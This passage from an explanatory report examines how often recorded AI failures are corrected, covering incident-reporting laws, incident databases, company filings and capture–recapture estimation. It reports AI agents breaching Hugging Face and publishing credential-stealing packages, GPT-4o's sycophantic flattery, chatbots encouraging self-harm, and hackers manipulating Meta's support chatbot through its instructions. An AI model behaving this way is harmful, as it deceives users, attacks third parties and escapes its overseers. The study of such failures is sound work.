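| What they must report | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Catastrophic harm (about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage); loss of control or theft of model weights that causes death or injury; some deception of the developer by the model | Similar thresholds for catastrophic harm, loss of control and theft |
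| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | 72 hours |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish reports | An annual aggregate | Reports are exempt from the public records law |
| Status, early December 2026 | In force | In force, with amendments in preparation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Singer and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

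The thresholds exclude nearly all the failures discussed so far. The chatbot in the earlier dosage example made 500 people ill, but New York's RAISE Act would not require its developer to report that, however serious the illnesses. It counts mass injury as catastrophic only if the model helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The European duty to report would probably apply if the illnesses were serious and the European law covered the model.

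California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet their reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI notified the EU, although LawAI thinks it was unclear whether it had to. The breach did no physical damage, and "property" in the EU's AI Act seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines extend the definition of a reportable incident to serious cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. OpenAI did not report an earlier episode, in May 2026, in which its agents flooded a public registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal credentials.

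The public learned about that year's breaches instead from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that the agents had breached and voluntary disclosures by the developers, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses. The reports would then include failures that somebody caught in time, and if they became public, the apparent correction rate could rise for a legitimate reason.

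The two state laws also apply only to model developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, so a bank that uses a biased credit model doesn't have to report it under either law. In Europe, Article 73 of the AI Act creates a separate reporting duty, which concerns providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of fundamental-rights law, so a discriminatory credit score could in principle qualify, but someone would still have to detect the discrimination and trace it to the model. Failures can also go unreported when they involve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the developers of these models often can't see what goes wrong after release, and argue for reporting along the whole deployment chain.

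Even a report that the law requires may never become public, and the record by definition includes only public reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU has no mandate to consolidate its incident reports or share them publicly. LawAI says that in California a developer need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. Readers could use an annual aggregate of such reports to count incidents, but probably not to follow any one of them to its correction. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes passing the confidential reports between states through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would let more officials see the reports but would not make them public.

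If a duty to report were perfectly effective and every report were published, the disclosure rate for the biased credit score in the earlier table would rise from 30% to 100%, and its inclusion probability from 0.8% to 2.6%. If the reports stayed confidential, the inclusion probability would not change. The duty might still prompt repairs, but these would correct unrecorded failures and so make the apparent rate too low.

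A duty to report can also discourage developers from looking for failures. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid incident reporting. California already requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. LawAI observes that developers choose which assessments to conduct, so they can limit what the state learns by assessing less thoroughly. It recommends pairing a wider reporting duty with an obligation to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

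## Measuring how often recorded failures were corrected

The 1,000-failure example used an invented apparent correction rate of 69%. Two studies of real databases come closer to measuring the rate, and documented corrections are much rarer in both.

### Responses in the AI Incident Database

Since early 2023, the editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged reports that contain a response to an incident. The database's *Defining an "AI Incident Response"* limits the term to a public, official statement from someone allegedly responsible for the system. The statement should normally explain what happened, why, and what the organisation has done or will do to repair the harm and prevent a repeat.

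*From Incidents to Insights* examined the database as of 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Editors had tagged 163 of the reports as responses, and these belonged to 48 incidents, or 5% of all incidents. One incident had 28 responses, and 25 incidents had one each.

After reading all 638 reports attached to the 48 incidents, the researchers concluded that 97% of the tagged responses did not fit the database's own definition. Many described the reactions of victims, campaigners or legislators. Others quoted a company spokesperson answering a journalist, often to blame somebody else. For example, when Sports Illustrated was accused of running AI-generated articles under invented bylines, its publisher said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote them.

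Only five reports were official and proactive. The paper gives this as five out of 163 in one place and five out of 64 in another. The figure to use is 163, which matches the paper's statement that 3.4% of all reports carried the tag. With that total, 158 reports (97%) failed to qualify, compared with 92% if the total were 64. The 64 appears only once, and neither the main text nor the appendices explain it.

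Five reports can cover at most five incidents, or 0.5% of the database. The paper describes three: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which posted racist messages within a day of its launch; a security robot that ran into a toddler; and Google's Gemini, which generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis. The companies said they would learn and improve but did not say what they would do differently. Even the robot maker's statement, which the AI Incident Database uses as an example of a response, has few details about prevention.

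Incidents were no more likely to have a tagged response when the culprit was known. The paper's percentages imply that about 4% of incidents had one when the same organisation had developed and deployed the system, compared with about 15% when both the developer and the deployer were unknown. Four-fifths of the incidents with unknown culprits involved deepfakes, and the responses editors had tagged were mostly public reaction. After students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates, the database collected 21 responses, which included parents' demands and legislators' proposals but no fixes by a developer.

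Whether the victim is a user or an organisation may also matter. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay harmed users, but opened a formal investigation within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. Legal pressure also seems to lead to more substantial responses. In seven of the incidents with responses, a company had harmed users with a system it both built and ran. Authorities held the company to account in three of these, using existing trade or data law among other means, and the responses in the other four were mostly insubstantial. When other businesses deployed a large technology company's language model and it misbehaved, the researchers found no response from the developer. With so few cases, these patterns are better treated as hypotheses than as estimated effects.

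A fault may have been fixed even if the database records no response. The developer may repair it and tell nobody, or announce the repair in release notes that no volunteer submits to the database. An organisation can also respond at length without changing anything. The 5% is therefore a poor estimate of the apparent correction rate, and it could be too high or too low.

### What happened after 1,060 incidents

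Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) provide a broader measure in *What Comes After Harm?*, a study of 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository. They used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to search each incident's summary and linked articles for ten kinds of action. The table gives the seven most relevant to correction.

| Action after the incident | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
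| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11% |
| Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% |
| Change in law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| Discontinuation of a product or feature | 47 | 4% |

Statements are far more common here than tagged responses are in the AI Incident Database, mainly because Xiao and colleagues counted any statement in the coverage, including denials. Tesla, for example, released vehicle logs to suggest that a driver had caused a crash. The 51% is therefore an upper limit for the "acknowledged" grade of correction.

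The paper does not report the share of incidents that reached the "changed" grade, but its figures put limits on it. Removals, design changes and discontinuations cover at most 26% of incidents, which is their total if no incident had more than one. The paper also reports that 28% of incidents had some "reform". That figure must include removals, since design changes, discontinuations and changes in law or policy add up to only 22%. Excluding every incident with a change in law or policy leaves at least 20%. Developers or operators therefore made a documented change after between 20% and 26% of incidents, or slightly more if their own policy changes count.

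This range probably overstates how often systems were repaired, because taking down one piece of harmful content doesn't change the system. It also depends on the model's coding, which agreed with human coders 87% of the time on samples split evenly between positive and negative cases. That average doesn't show how many of the positives are false in a category as rare as 4%. Xiao and colleagues also warn that they may have missed changes that companies never disclosed, which would make the range too low.

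In their first reading of the same 1,060 incidents, the researchers reached a much higher figure, judging that 671 (63%) had led to something more tangible than words. But they counted consequential investigations as well as redesigns and refunds, so quoting 63% as a correction rate would treat investigations as corrections.

This is a problem for anyone who cites past fixes as evidence that most failures get fixed. The record as a whole does not support that impression, so the impression must come largely from the few successes that people choose to cite. A low apparent rate also leaves less room for inflation by incomplete recording. If the apparent rate is 25%, the true rate can be at most 25 percentage points lower, compared with a gap of 52 points in the 1,000-failure example.

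### The GPT-4o rollback

One of those successes is OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025. The update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. The model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

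The failure was very conspicuous. CNN (2025) reported that the withdrawal followed users' screenshots of over-the-top praise, and OpenAI was also monitoring early use and user feedback. The software developer Simon Willison had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem, and he thought it notable that OpenAI had published a post about it at all (Willison, 2025).

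However, a few of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version, so it went ahead. Deployment did expose the problem, but it partly confirmed a concern that testers had already raised.

OpenAI initially attributed the sycophancy to several changes that had combined badly. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, it said, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". If so, the tendency existed before the update, and restoring the old version would reduce it to its earlier level without removing it. For example, if the old version gave sycophantic replies in 30% of the conversations that invited them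 and the update raised this to 50%, the rollback would have returned the rate to 30%.

Later research found that sycophancy was still common. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model it examined gave users more considerations in favour of their position than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. In *FIGS* (2026), eight recent models failed a sycophancy test between 26% and 64% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27% of the time. Instructing it to put accuracy first cut that rate to 3% but raised its failures for coldness from 1% to 16%, so changing a prompt may reduce one fault while increasing another.

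Pressure from the user also matters. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) scored models' advice on dementia care against seven criteria. GPT-5, which held up best of the four models, met all seven under the mildest prompt but averaged four under the strongest.

Sycophancy in Google's models similarly rose and then returned to roughly its starting level. On the scale used in *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average rose modestly from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0.

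A developer that checks a repair for sycophancy with only an older test could wrongly conclude that the problem is solved. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), recent models had sycophancy rates at or near 0% on an older test, which the researchers took to mean that the test had become too easy. Results from a second test support that interpretation. Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost perfect on the older test but showed one type of sycophancy half the time on a sample of ten prompts from the second.

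These studies use different tests and scales, so they can't show how much OpenAI's models have improved since April 2025. But they show that the grade of correction depends on how a coder describes the fault. A coder could describe it as the April update, which OpenAI acknowledged and withdrew, confirming that users were back on the earlier version. If the fault is instead the tendency to flatter, OpenAI acknowledged it and promised new training methods and launch tests, but nobody could mark it as "verified as fixed". Neither description covers the advice that users had already received. Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might make important life decisions based on answers meant only to please them.

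### Company filings

Company disclosures might supply the corrections that news reports leave out. In the United States, companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how well these filings reflect AI incidents in *Whose Risks Count?*. They collected 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident.

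They sorted incidents and risk warnings into the same 24 types of risk, then checked whether each company had warned of the type that matched its incident. In half of the 1,901 cases, the company did not warn of that type before the incident or in its next filing. In 44% it warned both before and after, and in 5% only after.

A matching warning often doesn't describe the incident. In April 2026, hackers persuaded Meta's support chatbot to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses. Meta had already mentioned attacks that manipulate AI systems through their instructions in its January annual report, so the incident counts as covered. In its next filing, Meta revised the warning only in general terms.

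Companies reported the incident in their filings in 33 of the 1,901 cases. In 23 others, they revised an existing warning to mention the particular product, technology or harm. Filings therefore contained something specific to the incident in about 3% of cases, so they supply little of the missing information.

The gap also varies by type of incident. Filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information people rely on. The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies rarely seem to have been reacting to their own failures, since only 6% of companies' first warnings about a type of risk came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company.

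The study measures disclosure, so it doesn't measure how many faults companies fixed. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after a crash in October 2023, and Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this and similar changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. The study also excludes companies that don't file with the SEC, such as OpenAI, so it doesn't cover the GPT-4o rollback. OpenAI has more incidents in the data than any company in the study except Alphabet.

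### Coding a random sample

Someone who needs a better apparent correction rate can measure it by drawing a random sample of recorded failures and grading each one.

1. Download a dated copy of a database, such as the snapshots that the AI Incident Database publishes. Merge entries about the same failure and remove any that don't fit the question.
2. Draw the sample with a random number generator, and don't replace difficult cases. Xiao and colleagues developed their categories from 200 incidents drawn from the 671 with tangible outcomes. That was sensible for finding kinds of action, but a correction rate from those 200 would be far too high.
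3. Describe each fault before looking for its correction. Where a bad version and an underlying tendency are both involved, grade them separately.
4. Spend the same time on every failure and search the same places, including company posts, release notes, recall notices and court records. Otherwise famous failures will appear to have more corrections simply because more people wrote about them.
5. Mark each grade "yes", "no" or "can't tell", with a date and a supporting quotation. A promise to fix something counts as acknowledgement at most, and "no" requires evidence that the fault continued.
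6. Have a second person grade the same failures without seeing the first person's answers.

Repeat incidents help with the fifth step. Paeth and colleagues describe "variants", incidents in which the same system causes similar harm for the same reasons. A variant after an announced repair is good evidence that the fault did not stay fixed. They also note that some harms have no clear end, so the one-year wait for "kept fixed" should start on the date of the announced change.

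A measure of agreement between coders should account for agreement by chance. Suppose two coders each mark 50 of the same 200 failures as "changed". They agree that 40 were changed and 140 were not, so they agree on 90% of the failures. If each had picked 50 at random, they would still have agreed on 62.5% on average. *Cohen's kappa* divides their agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, here (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.73.

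Language models can do some of the reading. Allmendinger and colleagues had one model code every incident and a second model recode a tenth of them. On 100 incidents, the first model reached a kappa of 0.92 against a human coder. Those labels covered the type of harm and who was involved. Grades of correction may be harder to assign, so they need their own check.

The "can't tell" cases will probably have the largest effect on the result. Suppose there is evidence that somebody changed 44 of the 200 failures and that 36 continued, but no evidence either way for the other 120. The documented rate is 22%, with a sampling error of about six points either way. If every unclear case was changed, the rate would be 82%. Dropping the unclear cases gives 44 out of 80, or 55%, but this assumes that unclear cases were changed as often as clear ones.

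A second random sample can narrow the range. The researcher picks 30 of the 120 unclear cases at random and investigates them more thoroughly, by testing the system directly or asking the developer. If the system was changed in six of the 30, it was probably changed in about 24 of the 120, and the estimate becomes 68 out of 200, or 34%. The uncertainty from the small follow-up alone gives a 95% range of roughly 27% to 45%. The researcher has to resolve nearly all of the 30, because a developer that fixed its fault is more likely to reply.

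## Estimating the missing from overlapping lists

Grading a random sample of recorded failures gives the apparent correction rate. To estimate the true rate, we also need to know roughly how many failures nobody recorded. One way to estimate that number is to measure how much two databases overlap. This method is called *capture–recapture* because ecologists developed it to count wild animals. They would catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later check what share of a fresh catch had marks.

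### Two lists and their overlap

Suppose list A has 200 failures, list B has 150, and 60 are on both. List A therefore caught 60 of B's 150, or 40%. If B's failures are typical, A also caught 40% of all failures, and since it holds 200, there must be 500 in total. In general,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of failures on both. The lists hold 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different failures, so the recorded share is 58% and 42% of failures are missing.

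This formula, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, is erratic when the overlap is small and useless when it is zero. Chapman's correction adds one to each count:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the lists above, Chapman's formula gives 497, close to the basic formula's estimate. But for lists of 20 and 15 failures with one in common, the basic formula gives 300 and Chapman's gives 167. A second match would halve the basic estimate to 150.

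*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives the variance of Chapman's estimate as (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]. The standard error in the example is about 41, so a rough 95% range for the total is 417 to 576, which would mean that between 30% and 50% of failures are missing. That range allows only for chance, and errors from false assumptions can be much larger.

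### Four assumptions that AI databases break

The method assumes that the population is closed, that every match between the lists is correct, that the lists are independent, and that every failure has the same chance of being on a given list.

A population is closed if nothing enters or leaves it between the two counts. An analyst can arrange this in principle by counting only failures that began in, say, 2024, but the lists of those failures keep growing. According to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, the AI Incident Database's counts change even for past years. Allmendinger and colleagues found that, among incidents with both dates known, the date a database gave for an incident was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and more than 485 days after for a quarter of them. If an analyst compares the lists too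 early, both will include the failures that were reported quickly and miss those reported slowly. The overlap will then be too large relative to the length of the lists, which makes the estimated total too low.

Matching records is difficult because what counts as one incident varies between databases. Agarwal and Nene found only six data fields common to the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and one of those is an ID number that each database assigns for itself, which leaves the title, description, date, developer and deployer. If an analyst recognises only 45 of the 60 true matches, the estimated total rises from 500 to 667 and the missing share from 42% to 54%. False matches lower both figures. Allmendinger and colleagues told their language model to keep records apart when unsure, because a wrong merge erases an incident while a missed one only leaves a duplicate. That rule is sensible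 for building a dataset, but it inflates a capture–recapture estimate because more true matches are missed.

The lists are also far from independent. *From Incidents to Insights* notes that AIAAIC draws mainly on news and trade media. The other two databases do too. Mengesha and colleagues think that the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database probably share many sources. Some entries are copied from one list to another. Agarwal and Nene list AIAAIC among the top contributors to the AI Incident Database, where it had submitted 25 of the 657 incidents by May 2024.

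Suppose there are really 1,000 failures. Lists of 200 and 150 would then have 30 in common by chance. If another 30 are on both because the two databases read the same newspapers, the overlap is 60, as before. The analyst again calculates 500 failures with 42% missing, when 710 of 1,000, or 71%, are missing. The table shows how the answer depends on how much of the overlap comes from shared sources.

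| Part of the overlap due to shared sources | Overlap due to chance | Total failures | Missing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 500 | 42% |
| A quarter | 45 | 667 | 57% |
| Half | 30 | 1,000 | 71% |
| Three-quarters | 15 | 2,000 | 86% |

All four rows fit the same two lists, so the lists can't show which row is right. If the editors of one database avoided cases that the other already had, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high. But inclusion in one AI database is probably positively correlated with inclusion in the other, so the two-list estimate is more believable as a minimum than as a best guess.

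Eight years after McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database, companies and governments had not built and shared their own incident collections in the way he had hoped. Such collections would have been especially useful here because they would not have to depend on journalists.

### Failures that are hard or impossible to record

The last assumption, equal chances, fails even when the databases work entirely separately. Write p₁ and p₂ for a failure's chances of being on each list. The expected overlap is N × E[p₁p₂], so the formula gives roughly

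estimated N ≈ true N × E[p₁]E[p₂] / E[p₁p₂]

If failures that are more likely to appear in one database are also more likely to appear in the other, p₁ and p₂ have a positive covariance and the estimate is too low.

In the earlier example of 1,000 failures, 100 conspicuous ones each had a 50% chance of reaching the record and 900 diffuse ones each had a 1% chance. Suppose two databases are compiled independently, each with these chances. Each list holds about 59 failures, with about 25 in common, so the formula gives an estimated total of 139. Together the lists hold 93 different failures, which is 67% of the estimated total but only 9% of the actual 1,000.

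Estimating the two kinds separately works for conspicuous failures but usually not for diffuse ones. Each list has 50 conspicuous failures, with 25 in common, which gives the correct total of 100. But each list has only nine diffuse failures, and the expected overlap is 0.09. More than nine times out of ten, the lists would have no diffuse failures in common, and nobody could tell whether there were 900 or 90,000.

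Splitting the lists by whether somebody corrected the failure gives a direct estimate of the correction rate, but that estimate can be much too high. In this example, the split gives about 84 corrected failures and 64 uncorrected ones, for a rate of 56%, compared with an apparent rate of 69% and a true rate of 17%.

Failures that no journalist could see are an even bigger problem, because they have no chance of appearing on either list. Adding 9,000 of them would leave both lists and the overlap unchanged, so the estimate would still be 139. Capture–recapture can estimate only how many of the failures that could have been listed are missing. An analyst who reports the result as a share of "all failures" is assuming that every failure could have been listed.

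Mengesha and colleagues counted six 2025 cases of chatbots and self-harm in the AI Incident Database and three in the OECD's monitor. They don't say how many cases appeared in both, but the overlap must be between zero and three, so Chapman's formula gives a total between 6 and 27. From usage data, they estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations that year in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. A case isn't the same unit as a conversation, and the 4 million rests on rough assumptions. Still, nearly all of those conversations were private and led to nothing a newspaper could report, so comparing news databases would not have detected them.

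### What more lists can repair

Two lists produce three counts: failures on A only, on B only and on both. The formula uses all three to estimate three unknowns, the total and each list's coverage, so no count is left to test whether the lists are independent.

Three lists give seven counts, one for each combination of lists a failure can appear on. These are enough to estimate how strongly each pair of lists is linked, usually with a *log-linear model*. The model predicts the number of failures in each combination, including failures on no list. In place of independence, it assumes that any link between two lists is equally strong among failures on the third list and failures not on it. Researchers can't test this assumption with the three lists alone, because the test requires the number of failures on no list.

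*Latent-class models* deal with unequal chances by sorting failures into hidden groups. Within a group, such as conspicuous failures, every failure has the same chance of being on a given list, and the lists are independent. The model infers the groups from the patterns of overlap, so it works best when a reasonable number of failures from each group appear on several lists, which diffuse AI failures would rarely do.

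Some analysts estimate only a minimum. Anne Chao's estimator puts the number of missing failures at f₁² / (2f₂), where f₁ is the number of failures on exactly one list and f₂ is the number on exactly two. This tends to be too low if some failures are harder to catch than others, so people call it a lower bound. But the formula is meant for many lists with similar coverage. With k lists, the result should be multiplied by (k − 1)/k, which halves it for two lists. Even then, it can be too high if some lists are much longer than others.

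None of these methods can estimate how many failures had no chance of being on any list. Adding a third news database would do little to address dependence between the lists if all three draw on the same newspapers.

### Deaths on the Central Mediterranean route

Capture–recapture works better where several organisations have their own ways of finding out what happened. Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, used it to estimate how many migrants died trying to cross the sea from North Africa to Europe. Their data come from the International Organization for Migration's Missing Migrants Project, which recorded 1,562 deadly incidents between February 2014 and December 2025, in which 25,712 people died or went missing.

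The project notes who reported each incident. Zens and Sigman sorted these sources into four lists: the United Nations and other intergovernmental bodies, governments, non-governmental organisations, and the media. They then fitted a latent-class model that lets the mix of incidents change by season and year. The model's 95% range is 2,170 to 2,952 incidents, so the project recorded between 53% and 72% of them. For deaths, the range is 31,922 to 41,413, so the project recorded between 62% and 81%.

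The share is higher for deaths because large incidents are easier to find. An incident with few deaths had just over a 60% chance of being reported, against about 75% for a large one. By the middle estimates, the missing incidents had about 11 deaths each, compared with 16.5 for the recorded ones. With AI, the missing failures could easily be more harmful on average than the recorded ones, since diffuse failures can do a lot of harm in total.

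Zens and Sigman also publish the full pattern of overlaps, so readers can try the simpler methods on the same data. The media reported 474 incidents, the other three kinds of source together reported 1,326, and 238 were on both lists. The two-list formula gives 1,326 × 474 / 238, or 2,641 incidents.

| Method | Estimated incidents | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|
| Two lists, assumed independent | 2,641 | 59% |
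| Three lists, log-linear model with links between pairs | 2,224 | 70% |
| Four lists, Chao's short formula | 3,344 | 47% |
| Four lists, Zens and Sigman's model | 2,482 (2,170–2,952) | 63% (53–72%) |

Chao's estimate, supposedly a lower bound, is the highest of the four and is above the top of the model's range. Multiplying the estimated number of missing incidents by three-quarters, the correction for four lists, lowers the total to 2,899. Coverage also varies widely between the lists, from 72% of recorded incidents for the intergovernmental bodies to 11% for governments, which pushes Chao's estimate up further.

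The two-list estimate is close to the model's, but this may be partly luck, because two errors shift it in opposite directions. Newspapers repeat official statements, which makes the overlap between the lists too large and the estimate too low. Pooling the years makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high, because the media were the strongest source in 2014 and 2015 and the intergovernmental bodies were the strongest later.

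Zens and Sigman tested several methods on simulated populations of 2,500 incidents. When incidents came from three hidden groups that differed in how easy they were to catch, a model that assumed independent lists accounted for only 40% of the missing incidents on average. Adding links between pairs of lists raised this to 86%, and the latent-class model reached 99%. The 99% figure is a little optimistic because the simulation created incidents in just the way the latent-class model assumes. The simulation also didn't test what happens when newspapers copy press releases within a group, which Zens and Sigman acknowledge would make their estimate of the missing incidents too low.

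The four lists are not really separate, either, since one team recorded all the sources. If that team sometimes stopped after noting the first source, the recorded overlaps are too small. Zens and Sigman expect this to make their estimate conservative, but in the two-list formula it raises the estimate. If the media had also reported 100 of the incidents that the project attributes only to other sources, the media list would grow to 574 and the overlap to 338, and the estimated total would fall from 2,641 to 2,252.

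Even so, the conditions are much better than for AI incidents. A death at sea is a fairly clear event, the project had already worked out which reports concerned the same boat, and coast guards and rescue organisations can learn of a sinking without reading about it. The estimate still covers only deaths that the project could in principle have documented, which may exclude deaths on a boat that sinks without survivors, wreckage or anyone who knew it had left.

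### Making an estimate for AI incidents

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate for AI incidents, or even a count of how many incidents the main databases share. Allmendinger and colleagues have done much of the necessary work by compiling a merged list, which has 2,872 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 more from the OECD's monitor. These figures don't show the overlap, but an analyst could try to reconstruct it from the data they released.

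An analyst making a new estimate should choose one kind of failure and a period that ended at least two years ago, so that slower reports have had time to arrive. The OECD's monitor allows downloads of only 100 results at a time, so collecting its list takes many searches, each covering a short period. The analyst should then apply one definition to every list. If the question is about harm, that means dropping AIAAIC's controversies and the OECD's hazards. The analyst should also merge duplicates within each list before comparing the lists.

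Allmendinger and colleagues first joined records that cited the same article or the same AI Incident Database number. They then looked for records with similar wording dated within 45 days of each other and had a language model decide which described the same incident. That window is probably too narrow for an overlap count, because one database may date a case by the harm and another by a lawsuit two years later. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes a tool that links new reports to existing incidents in the AI Incident Database, and a similar tool could suggest possible matches. A person should check the doubtful pairs, and the analyst should calculate the total twice, once counting the remaining doubtful pairs as matches and once not. Taking 50 random unmatched entries from one list and searching for each by hand in the other would also show roughly how many matches the software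 missed.

Sorting each incident's sources by type, as Zens and Sigman did, may be more informative than comparing whole databases. News reports, court filings, regulators' records and company disclosures could each form a list. Court filings and regulators' records are the most valuable, because they can document a failure before any journalist hears of it. The analyst would have to search every type of source for every incident, or the overlaps would be too small, for the reason given above.

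Researchers should estimate conspicuous and diffuse failures separately wherever the overlaps are large enough. Where they aren't, it is better to report that the number can't be estimated than to give a total dominated by conspicuous failures. A table like the one for shared sources, with a stated guess about which rows are plausible, would be more informative than a single figure with a narrow margin of error.

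Doerfler and colleagues describe a design that makes the two lists independent instead of assuming they are. One list is a random sample of the whole population, which they call an *anchor stream*, and the other can be unrepresentative to any degree. They applied the design to breast cancer recurrences in Atlanta, where one list came from hospitals' reports and the other from a review of 200 randomly chosen patients' records.

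Suppose a regulator has a register of 10,000 credit models, 40 of which are publicly known to be discriminatory. It audits 1,000 at random and finds 30 discriminatory models, of which four were already known. The other 26 came from a tenth of the register, so the full register should contain about 260 discriminatory models that were not publicly known, and the estimated total is 40 + 260 = 300. The public record would then hold 13% of the discriminatory models. Unlike a second news database, the audit can reach models that no journalist has heard of, but it needs a register to sample from and a test that detects discrimination.

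## Comparing the record with independent estimates of the total

Most kinds of AI system have no complete register for an auditor to sample from. A cruder method is to estimate the total number of failures from another source, such as user numbers, a survey or hospital files, and then calculate what share of that total the record contains.

An analyst usually estimates the total number of failures by multiplying the exposure by the failure rate, and often has to build each of these from smaller estimates. Their errors multiply, so if three estimates could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and their errors are unrelated, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 3.3. If all three are wrong in the same direction, it could be wrong by a factor of eight. A total this rough can still distinguish a record that holds half of all failures from one that holds a thousandth.

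### From weekly users to bad conversations

Mengesha and colleagues used this method to estimate the 4 million conversations about suicide and self-harm mentioned earlier. In their four-part form, the question was how many conversations each year involve an American user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot that encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. They found no source that gave the number, so they estimated it in five steps.

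1. Start with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, who numbered 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025.
2. Keep the 18% or so who are in the United States.
3. Scale up to all chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI sites, which was between 60% and 75%. This gives about 34 million American users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
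4. Assume that 0.15% of them have a relevant conversation each week, or about 51,000 people at the start and 365,000 at the end. Over the whole year, this comes to about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
5. Multiply by the share of undesired replies, which they took to be 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The result is about 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

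Interpolating between the user figures reproduces these totals and shows how much they depend on the last step. About four-fifths of the bad conversations in 2025 fall between January and July, when the assumed share was still 60%. The last three months contain more than a third of the year's relevant conversations but less than a tenth of the bad ones.

By the same arithmetic, growth in users can offset a repair. Between January 2024 and December 2025, the assumed share of bad replies fell more than sevenfold, but the number of users rose about sevenfold, so both months have roughly 130,000 bad conversations. A grader would mark the fault at least "changed", although the number of people encountering it was nearly the same in both months.

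### The reply shares come from hard tests

The 0.15% comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The later reply shares that Mengesha and colleagues assumed, 80% and 92%, are close to scores in the same post. OpenAI scored its August version of GPT-5 at 77% compliant with its desired behaviour on self-harm and its October version at 91%.

OpenAI got those scores from more than 1,000 conversations it chose because they were likely to draw a bad reply. It wanted a test on which its models would score well below perfect, and warned that the error rates were "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, includes the same warning, and OpenAI repeated the warning when it released GPT-5.4.

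OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the tests are hard because they are typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models, close to a "worst case". OpenAI had also measured live use and described undesired replies in sensitive situations as having "extremely low prevalence". That would be strong evidence against a 60% share if it meant that such replies were rare among sensitive conversations. But it could also mean that they were rare among all conversations, which would be true even if half of the sensitive ones went badly. OpenAI gave no figure that would show which meaning is correct.

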